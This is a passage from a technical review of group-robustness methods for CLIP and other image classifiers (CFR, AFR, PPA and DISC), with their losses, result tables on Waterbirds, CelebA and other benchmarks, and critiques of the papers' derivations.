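This moving average avoids recomputing the whole class's mean each time the head changes, and it leaves out misclassified images. You et al. give 0.9 as the coefficient. If that is $\gamma$ in the formula, each update keeps only a tenth of the old centroid, and $c_y$ is little more than the mean of the latest 16 positives. Under the more common convention, 0.9 is the weight of the old value, and the centroid reflects roughly the last ten updates.

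The negatives, $N(x)$, are 16 images from other classes, whether or not the tuned model classifies them correctly. CFR either draws them at random or takes the images most similar to the anchor. The calibration loss is then

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\,\in\,P(x)\cup\{c_y\}}\log\frac{e^{z_p}}{e^{z_p}+\sum_{n\in N(x)}e^{z_n}},$$

where $z_p$ and $z_n$ are the dot products of the anchor's embedding with a positive and a negative, divided by a temperature. This is the loss of the contrastive adapters with the centroid as an extra positive. You and colleagues also describe CFR as pushing anchors away from the centroids of other classes, but the negatives in the formula are individual images.

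A simplified case shows how this loss can reduce reliance on the background. Suppose the head is a matrix $W$ and each feature is the sum of a bird part $b$ and a background part $a$. The anchor is a waterbird on land, $v = b_{\text{water}} + a_{\text{land}}$. A typical positive is a waterbird on water, $v^+ = b_{\text{water}} + a_{\text{water}}$, and a typical negative is a landbird on land, $v^- = b_{\text{land}} + a_{\text{land}}$. Then

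$$Wv - Wv^+ = W(a_{\text{land}} - a_{\text{water}}), \qquad Wv - Wv^- = W(b_{\text{water}} - b_{\text{land}}).$$

The head has to shrink the direction that separates land from water to bring the anchor closer to the positive, and stretch the direction that separates the two kinds of bird to move the anchor away from the negative. This argument assumes that the anchor is a minority image. If the tuned model misclassified a waterbird on water because the bird was tiny, the anchor and most of its positives have the same background, so pulling them together doesn't shrink the land-water direction.

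### The loss over all the data

The calibration set may be small, and a head trained only on a few images could overfit to them. CFR therefore adds a cosine loss that covers the whole training set. With $u = f_\theta(v)$, it is

$$L_{\text{CS}}(x) = -\sum_{p}\cos(u, u_p) + \sum_{j}\cos(u, u_j).$$

You et al. introduce $u_p$ as images of the same class and $u_j$ as images of different classes, but below their formula they define them as images from the "same group" and "other groups". They must mean class, because CFR has no group labels during training, and a loss over true groups would push waterbirds on land away from waterbirds on water, which is the opposite of what the method is for.

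The full objective combines the two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda\sum_{x\in D_{\text{cal}}}L_{\text{cal}}(x) + \sum_{x\in D_{\text{all}}}L_{\text{CS}}(x),$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. The calibration loss fades once an anchor is much closer to its positives than to its negatives. The cosine loss gives every pair the same weight however well separated the classes already are, so it keeps pulling each class together.

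Neither loss contains the class embeddings, and CFR has no cross-entropy term like the one in contrastive adapters. If the model still predicts by comparing images with text, the image embeddings could therefore shift relative to the class embeddings. CFR's low learning rate of $10^{-5}$ limits the shift but doesn't rule it out.

### Results beside GroupDRO

The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent. The CFR results are for its best variant, which uses the centroid and random negatives. GroupDRO trains the same projection head with true group labels. The vision transformer is a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images (336 × 336 pixels).

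| | ERM | GroupDRO | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 45.6 / 94.1 | 75.1 / 83.8 | 76.9 / 77.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 52.8 / 93.9 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 73.7 / 81.1 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 18.5 / 90.0 | 68.3 / 75.0 | 54.4 / 62.8 |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 73.9 / 90.1 | 83.2 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 89.5 |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 57.9 / 97.6 | 90.8 / 96.4 | 88.2 / 96.8 |
| CelebA, ViT | 23.3 / 94.3 | 88.3 / 91.2 | 84.8 / 87.8 |
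| CheXpert, ViT | 14.1 / 90.5 | 67.0 / 73.5 | 64.1 / 73.5 |
| MetaShift, ViT | 89.2 / 97.4 | 93.9 / 97.4 | 93.7 / 95.5 |

CFR improves worst-group accuracy over ERM in all eight cases. With the vision transformer, it comes within four points of GroupDRO on every dataset. With ResNet-50, it slightly outperforms GroupDRO on Waterbirds but trails it by 10.4 points on CelebA and 13.9 on CheXpert.

Some of these differences are based on very few images. The smallest group in the MetaShift test set, outdoor cats, has 65 images. With ResNet-50, ERM's score corresponds to 48 correctly classified images and CFR's to 53.

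Recalibration can lower average accuracy a lot. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the average falls from 94.1% with ERM to 77.6%, which is 6.2 points lower than with GroupDRO. ERM's 94.1% can't be an average over classes, although You et al. describe it that way. Each class has half its test images on each background, so ERM's 45.6% accuracy on one group limits that class to 72.8% and the average of the two classes to 86.4%. They probably weight the groups by their share of the training data, as is common.

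With those weights, CFR classifies at most 77.9% of landbirds on land correctly, although this is by far the largest group and should be easy. On 4,795 images with the training set's group proportions, errors would rise from about 280 to about 1,070. The high worst-group score therefore partly reflects a model that does about as badly on its largest group as on its worst. With the vision transformer, average accuracy on Waterbirds falls by only 0.8 points.

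You et al. suggest that vision transformers are less prone to learn spurious features when text guides the fine-tuning. Their ERM results don't fit this well, because the transformer has the lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CheXpert. A more likely reason is the cleaner separation of core and spurious features, which the deep feature reweighting results also suggested.

On CheXpert, much of ERM's poor worst-group accuracy probably comes from class imbalance, and only part of it from race or gender. X-rays with an illness outnumber those without one by about nine to one. A classifier that always predicted "illness" would get 90.5% of the test images right, and ERM's average accuracy is no higher. Giving the two classes equal weight might recover a good share of CFR's gain, but You and colleagues don't report that test.

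### Testing the parts of the method

You and colleagues removed or replaced parts of CFR on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, random negatives | 76.9 | 88.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour negatives | 76.6 | 87.6 |
| Without the centroid | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Without the cosine loss | 69.7 | 87.1 |
| Centroid as the only positive | 60.2 | 76.6 |

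The cosine loss adds 7.3 points with ResNet-50 and 1.2 with the vision transformer. You et al. attribute the gain to the small size of the calibration set. But the tuned transformer makes fewer errors than the tuned ResNet-50, at least on test images, so its calibration set is probably smaller and its risk of overfitting greater. If their explanation is right, the cosine loss should help the transformer more. Varying the size of the calibration set would settle this.

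The individual positives matter more than the centroid. With ResNet-50, removing the centroid lowers the score by 3.9 points, while removing the 16 images lowers it by 16.7. The centroid-only version beats AFR (a reweighting method described below), but with the vision transformer it scores 7.0 points below JTT and 7.9 below Correct-N-Contrast, although You et al. write that it matches or outperforms all three. The centroid helps on all four datasets with both encoders, by 0.9 to 4.9 points. The largest effect was on handwritten digits whose colour predicts the class, where it raised worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 from 29.0% to 45.9%.

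Random negatives match or beat nearest neighbours in all eight comparisons that include the centroid, by at most 1.8 points. Without the centroid, nearest neighbours do better in three of eight. You et al. had expected nearest neighbours to do better, and suggest that the method is sensitive to the number of neighbours and needs larger batches. They varied batch size only with random negatives, so they didn't test whether nearest neighbours need larger batches.

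On Waterbirds, the group sizes offer a simpler explanation. About 95% of landbirds appear on land, so about 15 of 16 random negatives for a waterbird on land already share its background. Searching for similar images adds little. It may also do harm, because Waterbirds contains mislabelled birds, and a waterbird wrongly labelled as a landbird would be among the nearest negatives of a correctly labelled waterbird. This explanation doesn't fit CelebA as well. Only 48% of people without blond hair are men, so for a blond man the search could have found more useful negatives than random sampling, but random sampling still did better.

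You et al. also tried other values of $\lambda$ and other numbers of positives and negatives. With ResNet-50, the alternatives scored between 72.4% and 75.3%, with no clear trend, against 76.9% for the chosen settings. With the transformer, they scored between 85.8% and 87.1%, against 88.2%. All these scores come from the test set. If You et al. used them to choose the settings, the main results are somewhat optimistic, and a developer applying the method to Waterbirds from scratch should expect to score one to four points lower.

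They trained every method for 100 epochs and used the validation group labels to choose which epoch to keep.

### Reweighting the last layer by error

CFR moves features, but a developer could also keep ordinary cross-entropy and give more weight to badly predicted images. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, proposed such a method, known as AFR:

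1. Set aside 20% of the training data at random, and train the whole network on the other 80% by ERM.
2. For each image $i$ in the held-out part, record the probability $\hat p_i$ that the network assigns to the correct class.
3. Give the image a weight $\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}e^{-\gamma\hat p_i}$, where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in class $y$.
4. Retrain only the last layer on the held-out images, with the loss

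$$L_{\text{AFR}}(\phi) = \sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) + \lambda\lVert\phi - \hat\phi\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the last layer from the first step. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one. Here $\gamma$ controls how strongly errors count. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $\hat p = 0.05$ weighs about 52 times as much as one of the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. On Waterbirds, that value gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to an even split.

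Unlike JTT, AFR doesn't have to stop training its first model early, because it looks for errors among images the model wasn't trained on. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, AFR reached worst-group accuracies of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, and it took only 6% more time than ERM on average.

AFR is also fairly easy to tune. Qiu and colleagues chose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, however, every $\gamma$ between 0 and 30 clearly improved on ERM, and group labels for five validation images were enough to find near-optimal settings. This makes AFR more usable than most methods when the spurious attribute is unknown.

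Results on CelebA show a limit that other reweighting methods share. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men. A weight high enough to help blond men also gives blond women too much influence, which lowers accuracy on people without blond hair. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the most balanced weights that depend only on the first model's predictions and the class label, but it couldn't balance the groups either. With weights based on true group sizes, the last layer reached about 86%.

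AFR did much worse when You and colleagues ran it on CLIP. Worst-group accuracy was 48.4% on Waterbirds and 53.4% on CelebA with ResNet-50, and 73.4% and 70.0% with the vision transformer. The ResNet-50 figures are less than three points above ERM. Frozen features can't fully explain this, because deep feature reweighting with true group labels scored far higher on the same features. AFR's settings may have been unsuitable, since You and colleagues used one learning rate for all methods and listed no value for AFR's $\gamma$. CFR's lead over AFR is therefore weak evidence that moving features works better than reweighting.

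Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why methods like AFR work. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images separately in the training and held-out data, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced. They concluded that AFR succeeds because its weights balance the groups indirectly, and that deep feature reweighting probably sets an upper limit on how well last-layer methods can perform without group labels. Their experiments used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s and a text model, not CLIP.

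CFR mostly stays below that limit, with lower worst-group accuracy than deep feature reweighting in six of the eight cases that You and colleagues report. It does better by 3.7 points on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and by 1.4 points on MetaShift with the vision transformer. CFR's calibration set also gives extra influence to misclassified images, so part of its gain may come from the same indirect balancing. Training the head with weighted cross-entropy on the same calibration set would separate that part from the rest of the gain.

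### What later methods changed

Zhu and colleagues dropped the contrastive loss and instead improved the pseudo-groups and corrected for group size. Their linear classifier, PPA, beat CFR's published results in five of six comparisons. With ResNet-50, it led by 7.4 points on Waterbirds, 17.4 on CelebA and 9.3 on MetaShift, and its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.3%, compared with 77.6% for CFR. CFR led by one point on Waterbirds with the vision transformer.

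The comparison also includes WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the zero-shot classifier and an ERM classifier without inferring groups. With ResNet-50, it reached 85.6% on CelebA, nearly 12 points above CFR, but only 49.8% on Waterbirds.

Another approach learns the prompts and leaves the image encoder's head unchanged. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 81.2% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with ResNet-50, and 86.5% and 88.4% with ViT-L/14, after training fewer than 4,096 parameters. Three of the four figures are higher than CFR's. According to the paper, the method uses no group information in training or validation, a stricter condition than the one CFR met. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also mainly compares methods that meet this condition, and its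 tests include CheXpert.

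## Correcting a linear classifier for group frequency

After dividing each class into two pseudo-groups, Zhu and colleagues' method, PPA, trains one linear layer on frozen CLIP embeddings to predict an image's pseudo-group, correcting for how common each pseudo-group is. It then adds up the weights of the pseudo-groups in each class, which gives an ordinary linear classifier with one weight vector per class.

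### Group logit adjustment

Let $x$ be an image embedding, $h_g(x) = W_g \cdot x$ the score (or logit) of pseudo-group $g$, and $\beta_g$ the share of training images in that group. For an image in pseudo-group $\hat g$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp\big(h_{\hat g}(x) + \tau\log\beta_{\hat g}\big)}{\sum_{g}\exp\big(h_g(x) + \tau\log\beta_g\big)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the strength of the correction, not a temperature, and $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. PPA drops the offsets $\tau\log\beta_g$ at prediction time, as it does with the class frequencies in its biased classifier.

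The true groups of the Waterbirds training set show how large the offsets can be at $\tau = 1$.

| Group | Images | Share (%) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0 | −0.32 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0 | −1.51 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8 | −3.26 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2 | −4.45 |

If every score is zero, the predicted probabilities during training equal the shares in the table. The layer gives "waterbird on land" the same probability as "landbird on land" only when the rare group's score is 4.13 higher. Once PPA drops the offsets, this difference remains as a margin in favour of the rare group.

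PPA has to use the sizes of its pseudo-groups. At most 57 of the Waterbirds images it flagged can be landbirds, so the offset for flagged landbirds is −4.43 or lower, compared with −3.26 for the true group of landbirds on water.

The offset comes from *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021), which used it for rare classes. A developer can also train without offsets and subtract them from the scores afterwards. Menon and colleagues expect both procedures to give the same classifier when the training problem is convex, as it is for a linear layer with cross-entropy. But this requires a layer that can add a constant to each score. PPA's scores have no constant term, so the two procedures could give different classifiers.

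An offset can also work where reweighting fails. If a classifier already fits every training image with almost no loss, giving some losses a large weight changes little, but an offset still requires a larger margin for rare groups. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the two on portraits in which most young people are women and most old people are men. Replacing the weights in Learning from Failure with an offset raised accuracy on the minority from 62.2% to 66.5%. They trained whole networks and did not use CLIP.

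### Balanced group error and its optimal rule

PPA aims to minimise the balanced group error, which is the mean of the groups' error rates with every group counted equally. With $y_g$ for the class of group $g$ and $\hat y(x)$ for the prediction, it is

$$\mathrm{BGE} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} P\big(\hat y(x) \neq y_g \mid g\big).$$

A classifier that looks only at the background makes errors on 5% of the Waterbirds training images, but its balanced group error is 50%.

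To find the best possible rule, use Bayes' theorem to replace $p(x\mid g)$ with $P(g\mid x)\,p(x)/\beta_g$:

$$\mathrm{BGE} = \frac{1}{|G|}\int p(x)\sum_{g:\,y_g\neq \hat y(x)}\frac{P(g\mid x)}{\beta_g}\,dx.$$

The prediction for one image doesn't affect the others, so we can minimise the inner sum separately for each $x$. That sum covers the groups of every class except the predicted one. It is smallest when the predicted class is the one whose groups would have contributed most:

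$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_{g\in G(y)}\frac{P(g\mid x)}{\beta_g} = \arg\max_y\sum_{g\in G(y)}\exp\big(s_g(x)-\log\beta_g\big),$$

where $G(y)$ is the set of groups in class $y$, and $s_g(x)$ equals $\log P(g\mid x)$ up to a constant shared by all groups.

A classifier can have a lower balanced group error than another and also a lower worst-group accuracy. For example, error rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 40% in four groups have a mean of 10%, which is better than 12% in every group, but the worst-group accuracy is 60% rather than 88%.

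### Proposition 2

In their Proposition 2, Zhu and colleagues instead choose the class with the largest sum of the adjusted scores themselves, $\sum_{g\in G(y)}(s_g(x)-\log\beta_g)$. They call this rule Bayes optimal, meaning that no classifier has a lower balanced group error. The rule would justify adding up the group weights, because a sum of linear scores is also linear.

The proof by Zhu and colleagues, in Appendix A.2, assumes that the scores represent the true group probabilities and that the group frequencies are known. It correctly derives the sum of the ratios $P(g\mid x)/\beta_g$. The last step wrongly treats $\exp(s_g-\log\beta_g)$ as proportional to $s_g-\log\beta_g$, but an exponential is not proportional to its exponent. This error appears in both the conference supplement and the August 2025 revision.

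A small example shows that the conclusion fails too. Suppose the four groups are equally common, and an image's exponentiated adjusted scores are 0.9 and 0.01 for the two groups of class A, and 0.2 for both groups of class B.

| | Class A | Class B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentiated scores | 0.91 | 0.40 | A |
| Sum of scores | −4.71 | −3.22 | B |

Class A has a probability of 0.91/1.31, or 69%, but the rule in Proposition 2 selects class B, so the proposition is false as stated. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the exponentiated scores, so one very small factor can rule out a class that is otherwise the best match.

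It becomes true under an additional assumption. Suppose an image consists of a bird $b$ and a background $c$, the bird's appearance depends only on the class $y$, and the background's appearance depends only on the attribute $a$. Then $p(x\mid y,a) = p(b\mid y)\,p(c\mid a)$, and with $|A|$ for the number of attribute values,

$$\sum_a p(x\mid y,a) = p(b\mid y)\sum_a p(c\mid a), \qquad \prod_a p(x\mid y,a) = p(b\mid y)^{|A|}\prod_a p(c\mid a).$$

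The background factors are the same for every class, so both rules choose the class with the largest $p(b\mid y)$. This assumption is plausible for Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto separate backgrounds. It is less certain for CelebA, since blond hair may look different in photographs of men and women. With two classes, the rules also agree whenever the same class is more likely for every value of the attribute.

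Liu, Zhang and colleagues had already derived the correct rule, and their use of logarithms is valid. They assume that each image has exactly one attribute value, which can be determined from the image. Each class's sum then has only one nonzero term, so taking its logarithm doesn't change which class is chosen. During training, they guess the attribute value from a biased network and use only that value's offset. This argument doesn't extend to PPA, which also adds the scores of groups whose attribute value the image doesn't have.

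Some practical evidence supports adding scores. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind either 95% colour or 95% greyscale. An ordinary network reached 88.5% accuracy on a balanced test set. A network that predicted all 20 combinations of object and colour reached 90.3% when they divided its probabilities by the training frequencies and added them up, but only 87.3% without the division. A different network, with separate classifiers for colour and greyscale images, reached 92.0% when they added the raw scores. The networks were also trained differently, so these figures don't show which rule is better.

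Using the correct rule in PPA would add almost no computation. It would need four dot products per image instead of two, followed by four exponentials. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the two rules.

### What the sum and the offsets each remove

The same assumption about birds and backgrounds explains why adding scores can work. Without offsets, the score of a group approximates $\log P(y,a\mid x)$. Adding these over the attribute values gives

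$$\sum_a\log P(y,a\mid x) = |A|\log p(b\mid y) + \sum_a\log p(c\mid a) + \sum_a\log\beta_{y,a} + \text{constant}.$$

The background term is the same for both classes, so it cancels when we compare them. The group frequencies contribute only one number per class, which the offsets remove.

On Waterbirds, that number is −4.45 − 1.51 = −5.96 for waterbirds and −0.32 − 3.26 = −3.58 for landbirds. Without offsets, the classifier would favour "landbird" by about 2.4 on any background. The same calculation gives a bias of 5.0 towards "not blond" on CelebA and 1.0 towards "dog" on MetaShift.

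We can compare these figures with the tests in which Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the method. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) with ResNet-50.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Projection, no offsets | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Offsets, no projection | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Projection and offsets (PPA) | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
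| Offsets with true group labels | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

With the projection in place, the offsets add 61.7 points on CelebA, 29.9 on Waterbirds and 4.6 on MetaShift. The datasets fall in the same order when ranked by calculated bias. This match is only rough evidence, because the calculation uses true group sizes and a linear layer may approximate the probabilities poorly.

Better pseudo-groups would improve PPA little on CelebA and MetaShift, where it is already within 0.5 points of the version that uses true group labels. GroupDRO also uses true group labels but scores at least 7 points lower than that version of PPA on all three datasets. GroupDRO trains the projection head instead of a new linear layer, so the different training loss may not explain the whole gap.

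### The strength of the offsets

Zhu and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0 to 2. Average accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ rose, while worst-group accuracy was usually highest near $\tau = 1$. For their main results, they searched values between 0.8 and 1.2 and used 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on MetaShift.

Fixing $\tau$ at 1 instead of tuning it lowers worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 90.8% to 89.8% on MetaShift, but raises average accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.3% to 91.3%. A larger $\tau$ shifts the decision towards "waterbird", and landbirds make up 77% of the training images, which would explain the lower average with the tuned value.

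Zhu and colleagues take the optimum near $\tau = 1$ as support for their theory. The correct rule also has its optimum at $\tau = 1$, so this result can't distinguish that rule from Proposition 2. Menon and colleagues say that other values of $\tau$ can help when a model's predicted probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough.

A developer without group labels could set $\tau$ to 1. The scores above would still be somewhat optimistic for that developer, because Zhu and colleagues chose the training epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

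### Results on five tests

The table compares PPA with an ordinary linear probe. Each entry gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent, except for BAR, which has no average.

| | ResNet-50, probe | ResNet-50, PPA | ViT-L/14, probe | ViT-L/14, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.9 / 93.5 | 84.3 / 88.3 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 87.2 / 94.6 |
| CelebA | 11.9 / 94.7 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
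| MetaShift | 75.4 / 94.4 | 90.8 / 94.7 | 84.6 / 96.7 | 94.8 / 96.8 |
| Living-17 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 65.0 / 92.5 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 85.0 / 98.1 |
| BAR | 54.9 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

With ResNet-50, the final layer has four weight vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 4,096 trained parameters. This is 0.016% of the 25.6 million parameters that Zhu and colleagues count for the encoder, more than the "less than 0.01%" in their abstract. Adding the vectors in pairs leaves 2,048 parameters for prediction. The biased classifier has another 2,048 parameters, which PPA discards after training.

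PPA's lead over the best competing label-free method varies widely. With ResNet-50, it beats contrastive adapters by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA, where 1.1 points correspond to two of the 180 blond men in the test set. Such small leads mean little, particularly since the baselines don't all come from the same experiments. The lead is clearer on MetaShift with ResNet-50 (4.6 points over zero-shot classification) and on CelebA with ViT-L/14 (5.6 points over CFR).

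The BAR results are also based on few images. Every worst-group figure that Zhu and colleagues report for BAR matches a whole number of correct answers out of 82, the number of test images for throwing. With ResNet-50, PPA's 76.8% corresponds to 63 correct images, which is far more than the linear probe's 45 but only two more than zero-shot classification's 61. With ViT-L/14, PPA gets 75 right, JTT 74 and the probe 73.

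The gain on Living-17 is harder to explain. Zhang and Ré list groups of nearly equal size, which would leave the offsets little true imbalance to correct. Zhu and colleagues say they follow Zhang and Ré's procedure, but they list 2,340 training images for majority groups and 117 for minority groups. If these figures are right, the offsets have a 20-to-one imbalance to correct.

Later papers sometimes mix results from the two encoders. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists PPA at 87.2% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA in one row, but the Waterbirds figure is for ViT-L/14 and the CelebA figure is for ResNet-50.

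### Prompts, adapters and other encoders

The offsets can also be used without a linear layer. In one version, Zhu and colleagues learn a prompt for each pseudo-group, made of 16 trainable vectors followed by the class name. The text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, and the group's score is the similarity between that embedding and the image. They also train adapters with the same loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

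| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, prompts, ordinary training | 61.7 | 35.0 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, prompts, PPA | 83.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| ViT-L/14, prompts, ordinary training | 74.0 | 26.7 | 91.9 |
| ViT-L/14, prompts, PPA | 87.4 | 85.6 | 93.7 |
| ViT-L/14, adapter, ordinary training | 79.3 | 54.4 | 90.6 |
| ViT-L/14, adapter, PPA | 83.3 | 88.3 | 92.3 |

PPA improves on ordinary training in every case. The linear version is the best of the three or within 0.4 points of the best on all three datasets with both encoders. It also takes less compute than learning prompts, which requires running the text encoder forwards and backwards at each training step.

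Training more than the linear layer doesn't help PPA much. With ResNet-50, fine-tuning the whole model gave 83.7% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 89.5% on MetaShift, at most 0.7 points better than training only the linear layer. A two-layer network on the frozen embeddings was slightly worse than the linear layer on all three. This suggests that the frozen embeddings aren't what limits PPA on these datasets.

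PPA's worst-group accuracy also varies less across encoders than an ordinary probe's. On Waterbirds, PPA reached 83.6% with ResNet-101, 83.5% with ViT-B/32 and 84.4% with ViT-B/16, while the probe reached 62.9%, 56.8% and 66.5%. Across all five encoders, PPA's scores differ by less than four points, compared with almost 59 for the probe.

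## Finding spurious concepts with a concept bank

PPA and other group-inference methods estimate which images break the spurious correlation, but they don't identify the spurious attribute. To check the estimates, a developer has to look through the flagged images. Concept-based methods first identify a suspected spurious attribute, such as "bed" for a cat classifier, and then correct for it. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISC, a concept-based method that repeats both steps throughout training.

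Wu and colleagues tested DISC on convolutional networks trained as ordinary image classifiers, using a ResNet-50 for three datasets and a DenseNet121 for the fourth. They did not test it on CLIP or any other contrastively trained model.

### The concept bank and its directions

A concept bank is a list of nameable properties with example images of each. DISC's bank has 224 concepts in six categories. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion, using the concept's name as the prompt. They found generated images cleaner than photographs. In an existing collection of concept photographs, for example, pictures of trees often included people.

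| Category | Examples | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | blackness, redness | All four datasets |
| Texture | stripes, dotted, wrinkled | All four datasets |
| Nature | bamboo, forest, water | MetaShift, Waterbirds, FMoW |
| City | bench, fence, streets | MetaShift, FMoW |
| Household | bed, sofa, curtain | MetaShift |
| Others | cat, dog, beak, car | MetaShift |

A person chooses the categories for each dataset based on what its images could contain, and this choice limits which concepts DISC can identify as spurious. The Waterbirds bank leaves out "bird" and "beak", so DISC can't mistake them for spurious concepts. The MetaShift categories, however, include "cat" and "dog", which are the dataset's two classes.

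DISC represents each concept by a concept activation vector (CAV), an idea from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It fits a linear classifier to separate the network's features for 150 images of the concept from those for 150 random images of other concepts. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$ and $v$ is the CAV for "bed", then $v\cdot g(x)$ should be larger for images with beds.

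A CAV can also be meaningless. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and in that many dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 300 images into two groups, even if the groups are random. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* therefore trains several CAVs for each concept and keeps the concept only if its measured effect on a class is consistent across them, but DISC's algorithm does not include this test.

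### Scoring a concept by its instability

Core and spurious concepts both correlate with the class, so correlation alone can't tell them apart. DISC assumes that the influence of a spurious concept varies between different parts of the training data, while that of a core concept stays the same. It measures this variation as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM and use its features and predictions to divide each class into clusters. Wu and colleagues used two clusters per class on MetaShift and three on the other datasets, guided by how well the clusters separated.
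2. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", so that every environment contains all classes. Shuffle the combinations every epoch.
3. In each environment, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer.
4. Measure how far a training step along this gradient would push each class towards the concept, and take the variance of that push across environments.

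Let $\omega_c$ be the last layer's weights for class $c$, $G_j$ the $j$-th environment and $v_i$ the CAV of concept $i$. The push, which Wu and colleagues call the concept tendency score, is

$$t_{ij}^{(c)} = -\,v_i\cdot\nabla_{\omega_c}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G_j}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

For cross-entropy, with $p_c(x)$ for the predicted probability of class $c$, this works out to

$$t_{ij}^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G_j}\Big[\big(\mathbf{1}[y=c]-p_c(x)\big)\; v_i\cdot g(x)\Big].$$

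The score is positive when images of class $c$ show the concept and the network doesn't yet give that class enough probability. The concept's dominant class $c_i$ is the class with the largest total score over all environments. The concept sensitivity is then

$$S_i = \mathrm{Var}_j\big(t_{ij}^{(c_i)}\big).$$

The definition in *Discover and Cure* lacks the minus sign. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so the sign matters. With two classes, omitting it would reverse the dominant class, and DISC would treat beds as typical of dogs. The proof in the appendix uses the correct sign, so the omission is probably a typo.

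Suppose there are two environments, each half cats and half dogs, and the network still gives every image a 50% probability of being a cat. Let $v_i\cdot g(x)$ be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 otherwise. Beds appear in 80% of the cat images in one environment and 10% in the other, and never with dogs. For the class "cat", the bed concept's scores are $0.5\times0.5\times0.8=0.2$ and $0.025$, with a variance of 0.0077. If a cat's ears are visible in every cat image and no dog image, the "cat ears" concept scores 0.25 in both environments, with a variance of zero. Only the bed gets a positive sensitivity, even though the ears are more strongly connected to the class.

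### Mixing concepts into the other classes

The cure adds a class's spurious concepts to images of the other classes. For each class, DISC samples images of its dominant concepts, with probabilities proportional to their sensitivity. It blends each of these with a training image $x$ from another class and keeps that image's label:

$$x' = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{concept}},\qquad y'=y.$$

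Wu and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.5, so an image of a dog is, on average, blended equally with an image of a bed. The blended image keeps the label "dog". After each epoch, DISC recomputes the CAVs and sensitivities with the updated network, because correcting one correlation may lead the network to rely on another.

DISC uses the sensitivities to choose which concepts to add, but it does not match the number of beds it adds to dog images to the number already in the cat images. If few cat images contain a bed and DISC adds one to many dog images, a bed becomes evidence for "dog".

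On ISIC, the average sensitivity of the top three concepts dropped to almost zero during DISC training but rose and stayed high under ERM. Wu and colleagues conclude that the spurious concepts no longer affect the DISC model. This is plausible, but the factor $\mathbf{1}[y=c]-p_c(x)$ also approaches zero when a network memorises its training images. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept. Performance on new images is a better test.

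### When the stability assumption fails

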